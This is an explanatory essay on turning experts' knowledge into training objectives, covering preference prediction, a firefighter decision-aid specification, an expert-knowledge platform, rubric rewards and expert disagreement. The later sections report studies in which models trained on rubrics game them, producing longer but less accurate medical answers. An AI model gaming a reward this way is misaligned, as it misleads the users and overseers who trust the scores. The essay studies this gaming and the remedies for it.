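Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria accounted for $0.165/0.292$, or about 57 per cent, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

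The full model might do better by picking up on misleading features, such as signs of when someone posted a story, so the researchers looked for such features and removed or adjusted for them. They also used capture-recapture, the method for estimating how many steps two experts both omitted, to estimate how much undiscovered criteria would improve accuracy. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that more criteria would raise it only to 0.668. Using better instructions and larger models to score the criteria did not close the gap with the full model either.

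| Field | Share of predictable preference that the criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Creative writing and peer review | 34–39% |
| Programming | 8–28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Humour | about 15% for votes on jokes |

The small gap for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment. They were largest for community votes and smallest for selections by editors or prize juries. For academic papers, the criteria accounted for 64 per cent of what the full model could predict about prizes and 58 per cent of what it could predict about citations. This is mildly encouraging for training a learner on a few experts' choices, though choosing among finished papers, as a prize jury does, is quite different from performing surgery.

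Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They have ruled out several other explanations, but haven't shown directly that people use knowledge they can't express. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Some of the gap may therefore consist of qualities that people can name but a language model can't reliably detect. Novelty is a good example because the model that scores a criterion reads one text at a time, while the full model has trained on thousands of others and can compare the text with them.

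Ignoring the gap leads to worse choices, whatever it consists of. When the two models disagreed about which paper in a group would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-only model. For decisions on whether to accept a paper, it was right 2.1 times as often.

The researchers also tested the effect of selecting new texts by stated criteria. Language models generated a set of replies to each prompt, and the full model and the criteria model each ranked them. The full model's top-ranked reply came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked reply reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model lost of the stated criteria.

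Some of this asymmetry follows from the design, because the full model receives the criteria scores as inputs while the criteria model never receives the text. Nobody judged the generated replies, so both models could have been wrong about them. The experiment only involved picking from existing replies, and Spangher and colleagues left the harder test of training a model to maximise the criteria for later work.

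### Which omissions these methods can fill

Limits and priorities are the easiest omissions to fill with comparisons, because the learner can pose trade-offs that the expert never faced at work. Someone could ask the neonatal nurse to choose between a policy that gives two more false alarms and one that warns slightly later, and then vary the numbers. But the nurse would be judging imagined cases and might decide differently on the ward. Corrections avoid this problem because they respond to what the learner does in real cases, but the learner has to come close to a real mistake before the nurse can correct it.

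Comparisons can also cover situations that the expert rarely meets. For example, a driver can say which of two simulated cars handled a burst tyre better. Such comparisons help the learner judge its own attempts, but they don't show it how to steer. It needs demonstrations or practice to learn that.

A learner can tell an expert's possible reasons apart when they lead to different choices. For example, it can ask the accountant who copies a spreadsheet whether they would still want a separate copy if the program kept every old version. A yes would suggest that the auditor is the reason for the copy. But someone has to think of both reasons before the learner can ask, and an interview is a better way to discover a reason that nobody has thought of.

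Cues missing from the recording are the hardest to recover. Videos of a colonoscopy don't capture the resistance of the scope, so a surgeon comparing two of them can't use it. A language model can't extract it from a thousand transcripts either. The full model of Spangher and colleagues can use qualities that nobody has named, but only if they are in the text. A surgeon who is holding the scope while correcting a learner feels the resistance, so the correction reflects the cue even though the recording lacks it. The learner would know that it had made a mistake, but would need another sensor to find out why.

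## Turning recovered knowledge into a training objective

A surgeon who tells an engineer that the scope felt stiff has identified a cue, but a learner can't train on that explanation. Someone has to fit a force sensor to the scope and record more procedures. Other kinds of recovered knowledge need other conversions, each of which can introduce its own errors.

| What the expert supplied | How it enters training | What can still go wrong |
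|---|---|---|
| A cue, such as the resistance of the scope | A new recorded input | Earlier recordings lack it, and the sensor may not measure what the surgeon feels |
| A rare incident, such as a burst tyre | A training or test scenario | The simulator may get the physics wrong, or so many bursts in training may make the learner too timid |
| A limit, such as never giving a certain drug without a colleague's check | A constraint | The designer may mistake a safety margin for the limit, or two constraints may conflict |
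| A priority, such as avoiding a school over saving time | A weight in the reward function, or a set of comparisons | The weight may be wrong for larger trade-offs than the expert considered |
| A reason, such as an auditor's need for the original figures | A condition on a rule, or an explanation in the training examples | The reason may be plausible but false |
| A judgment that resists words, such as the look of a sick baby | Labelled examples | The learner may rely on something else the examples share, such as the lighting on one ward |

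It is easy to turn an expert's limits into a poor training objective. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes adding them to the reward function, which is convenient because the training method can stay the same. But if breaking a limit only incurs a penalty, the learner may still break it when doing so earns enough reward. Interviews are especially useful for finding limits because constraint inference misses those the expert could keep without giving up any reward.

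For the last row, labelled examples are safer than a list of criteria, because choosing texts by stated criteria misses some of people's unstated preferences.

### A worked specification

Klein's lieutenant ordered a crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement. If a fire service wanted a program to help officers decide when a crew should leave, the designer would have to choose some things the lieutenant did not say. The last column of the table below marks each of these points and gives one possible choice.

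| Part of the specification | What the lieutenant's story supplies | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The lieutenant ordered everyone out | Whether the program gives orders or advice. *Choice: advice* |
| Inputs | The room was too hot and the fire too quiet | Which sensors to use and where. *Choice: a thermometer, microphone and heat camera on each helmet* |
| Meaning of "too hot" | Too hot for a small kitchen fire | What temperature to expect from a fire of a given size. *Choice: learn it from simulated fires* |
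| Constraint | The crew's lives came before the house | How much risk is acceptable. *Choice: advise leaving if the chance of imminent collapse is above 1 in 1,000* |
| Reward | Putting the fire out was the original goal | How to measure success within the constraint. *Choice: the value of the property saved* |
| Exceptions | The story includes no rescue | How much more risk to accept if someone is trapped. *Choice: show the estimated risk and leave the decision to the officer* |
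| Scenarios | One fire in one house | What to vary and how often. *Choice: vary the floor, the fire's location and faults such as a kinked hose, and keep some houses for testing* |
| Labels | The lieutenant felt uneasy before knowing why | Whose unease counts. *Choice: five commanders mark when they would leave each simulated fire* |

The story provides most of the cues but almost no numbers. It would be easy to make up a threshold for "too hot", such as 60 degrees. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report on a commercial platform that organises experts' knowledge for AI agents, sensibly allows a phrase such as "slightly hot" to become a numerical range only if measurements or a reviewed definition support it.

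The constraint is harder. "Put the crew first" can't mean accepting no risk, because then no crew would enter a burning building. Let $p$ be the chance that the floor is about to collapse, $L$ the cost of staying if it does, and $C$ the cost of leaving if it doesn't. Ignoring other costs, leaving is better when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore treats a collapse under the crew as 999 times as bad as a needless withdrawal. The lieutenant never gave such a number. The order to leave shows only that the lieutenant thought the danger was too great to accept. A designer could narrow the range of possible limits by asking commanders to compare cases, but the fire service should approve the final figure, because that figure determines what risks its employees take.

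How often each scenario appears in the simulations also affects the advice. Suppose that 1 in 100 real house fires has a hidden fire in the basement, but the designer puts one in half of the simulated fires so that the learner sees enough of them. When the evidence points neither way, the learner will report a 50 per cent chance of a basement fire, although the true chance is 1 per cent. Unless the designer corrects for this, the program will advise leaving far too often, and officers may start to ignore it.

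Before training, the designer can check whether the reward function agrees with the experts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of complete runs matches an expert's. Its user study used rankings of 12 runs, although the "expert" ranking came from the task's own evaluation metric. Commanders could rank 12 simulated fires in the same way. If they rank a run that keeps the crew safe but leaves the house badly damaged above one that saves the house but nearly ends in a collapse, and the reward function ranks them the other way, the designer knows something is wrong with the reward function.

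### Systems built from experts' accounts

*KUPAS MASTER* describes a platform that starts from interviews and ordinary work records. For each case, the platform records the context, the cues, the expert's judgment and action, the limits on what the expert may do, and the outcome. It then sorts the reusable parts into six libraries: rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, corner cases and skills. Negative examples are mistakes and how people corrected them. Corner cases are unusual situations in which a normal rule may fail. Skills are procedures that an agent can follow.

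One contributor mediates disputes over workplace injuries, and two interview files yielded 167 entries. An agent used these entries to answer a question about an accident that happened during a detour to collect a child after work. It distinguished the mediator's job from the formal decision on whether the accident counted as a workplace injury. An agent without the contributor's material did not make this distinction clear.

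The company behind the platform evaluated its own product on 177 questions from the fields of 20 practitioners. A language model scored the answers out of 100.

| Agent | What it could consult | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing extra | 70.63 | 16.2 seconds |
| Base model with document search | The original files | 79.75 | 34.0 seconds |
| Full platform | Libraries built from the same files | 89.58 | 57.1 seconds |

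The full platform beat both alternatives on 176 of the 177 questions. Its answers may have been better, or the scorer may have given higher scores to structured answers, and people did not check the scores. People had also finished verifying only nine of the 818 candidate library entries in the review records.

The second and third agents could both draw on the interviews, so the 9.83-point gap between them measures the value of organising the material, not how much interviews add to work records. The platform's model also looks up entries as it works, without being retrained, so a wrong rule is easy to correct. However, the results don't show what would happen if a learner trained on the rules.

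Other projects also do not produce a training objective. *Employing Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Intelligent Agent System Requirements* (Burns, Barnocky and colleagues) used 17 interviews to determine what software for military trainers should do. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) turns experts' causal reasoning into written instructions for a language model, including a list of things it must not do, and leaves rigorous evaluation to future work. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) came closer, because the telescope-scheduling system it studied has an adjustable reward function. The team interviewed people about the system using cognitive task analysis, but used the answers to improve the interface and operators' trust.

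No published study appears to have built a reward function from cognitive task analysis and compared it with training on demonstrations alone. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) listed how to use experts' knowledge to define states, actions and rewards as an open question, and it still seems to be one. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on experts' checklists.

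### Checklists as rewards

A rubric is a checklist for judging an answer, often written for one particular question. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is usually a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The learner writes answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

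Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, built a rubric from explanations by experts at the investment company Vanguard. Their learner rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, giving the most weight to preserving what the user wanted to know. Before training, they checked the judge's rubric scores against the experts' grades.

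After training on these criteria plus an automatic measure of search quality, the learner found an answer in the top three results for 74.0 per cent of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone gave 71.9 per cent, the same as not rewriting the question. However, the test questions covered general knowledge rather than finance. The study also didn't try a rubric written without experts, so some of the gain may have come from the language model that applied the rubric.

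*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with expert-written answers, which are close to demonstrations. It tested models on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Reward from a judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
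| Rubrics a language model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a language model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics beat copying by 14.4 points, but the test also uses physicians' rubrics, which favours that method. The physicians' rubrics beat rubrics written without reference answers by only 2.8 points, so much of the improvement did not depend on physicians writing the criteria. Rubrics also don't always beat copying. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model trained to copy example answers scored 35.1 on HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics scored 31.9.

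A bigger problem is that a learner can satisfy a rubric and still give worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three leading language models compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

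About 90 per cent of the weight in those rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. A language model had written them, but physicians' criteria in HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76 per cent, on things to include. This is understandable, because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. Asking experts what a novice would get wrong, as critical decision interviews do, should produce more criteria for what an answer should avoid.

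Adding up the criteria can rank a worse answer above a better one, even when each criterion is sensible. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the answer is graded on ten equally weighted criteria. One criterion is explaining when to seek urgent care, and the others cover matters such as fluids and thermometers. An answer that omits urgent care but meets the other nine scores 0.9, while one that includes it and meets four others scores 0.5. Unequal weights only partly help. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0 and optional ones at 0.3, so four optional criteria still outweigh one essential one.

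*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this incentive by editing a model's medical answers before any training. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

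The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets all of them. Each group also includes a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table compares the small model's scores on question-specific criteria with its scores on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Model | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
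|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping helped on both measures, but the model still did much worse on the agreed criteria than it had before training. An answer can still make up for failing one group by passing others, so if urgent care is a limit, it needs to be a condition on the whole answer.

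A different remedy, in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out criteria at random during training so that the learner can't exploit a fixed list. This reduces gaming, but can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. In an example of such a gap from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a question asked for a probability that couldn't be determined from the evidence, yet a machine-written rubric gave 64 more points to a confident answer of 0.0 per cent than to an honest reply.

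### When expert knowledge deserves copying

If an expert's judgment is wrong, a training objective that captures it perfectly can still teach the learner a mistake. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, was much more sceptical of expert intuition than Klein, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those patterns through practice and feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions.

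A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players can't predict the next card, but the odds are stable and a skilled player can learn them. Kahneman and Klein contrasted poker with picking individual stocks or forecasting politics many years ahead, where experience gives people little they can reliably use.

It makes sense to apply the two conditions to each judgment separately, because an expert can meet them for one part of a job but not another. Firefighters find out within moments whether water is controlling a fire, which is a good reason to trust the lieutenant's sense that this fire was behaving strangely. Few firefighters experience enough floor collapses to learn how long a floor will last, so a designer should rely on engineering tests for that judgment.

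Experts can also lack feedback when things go well. If a neonatal nurse stops a feed and the baby stays well, the nurse may have prevented the disease or reacted to a false alarm, and nothing on the ward will show which. Comparing the records of many similar babies is then a better guide than the nurse's experience.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgments about what is happening or will happen, not to decisions about how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. A nurse can learn from years of feedback how often each occurs, but how to weigh one against the other is a question of values, on which the hospital and the parents also have a say.

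### When experts disagree

Experts who meet both conditions still disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case and how a physician responded to it.

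A designer should therefore begin by checking whether the experts had enough information. The odds that experts disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medical question was itself uncertain. Supplying the missing details is worthwhile, but it won't bring experts close to full agreement, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

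Experts may also be describing different situations. One might explain how to handle a routine case and another an emergency, so both can be right. *KUPAS MASTER* compares the conditions under which each rule applies before merging them. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sets of situations that two rules cover, the rules conflict only in

$$\{x \in D_1 \cap D_2 : \text{the two recommended actions are incompatible in } x\}$$

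If this set is empty, the designer can keep both rules with their conditions. If it isn't, the platform records the conflict and keeps the rule inactive until someone resolves the conflict. When nobody knows whether a case is an emergency, the agent has to ask.

Resolving a real conflict between experts depends on what they disagree about. If two fire commanders disagree about whether a quiet fire usually means a fire below, incident records may show who is right. If they disagree about how much risk a crew should take to save a house, records can't settle it, and someone with authority over the fire service has to decide. If two surgeons use different techniques that work equally well, the designer can teach either one or label them as alternatives. Averaging the techniques could produce a procedure neither surgeon would perform.

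Some disagreement will remain, and the training data should preserve it. If three physicians accept an answer and two reject it, a majority label makes the case look the same as one where all five accept it. Keeping the individual verdicts lets a learner predict how likely experts are to disagree, so it can refer contentious cases to a person.
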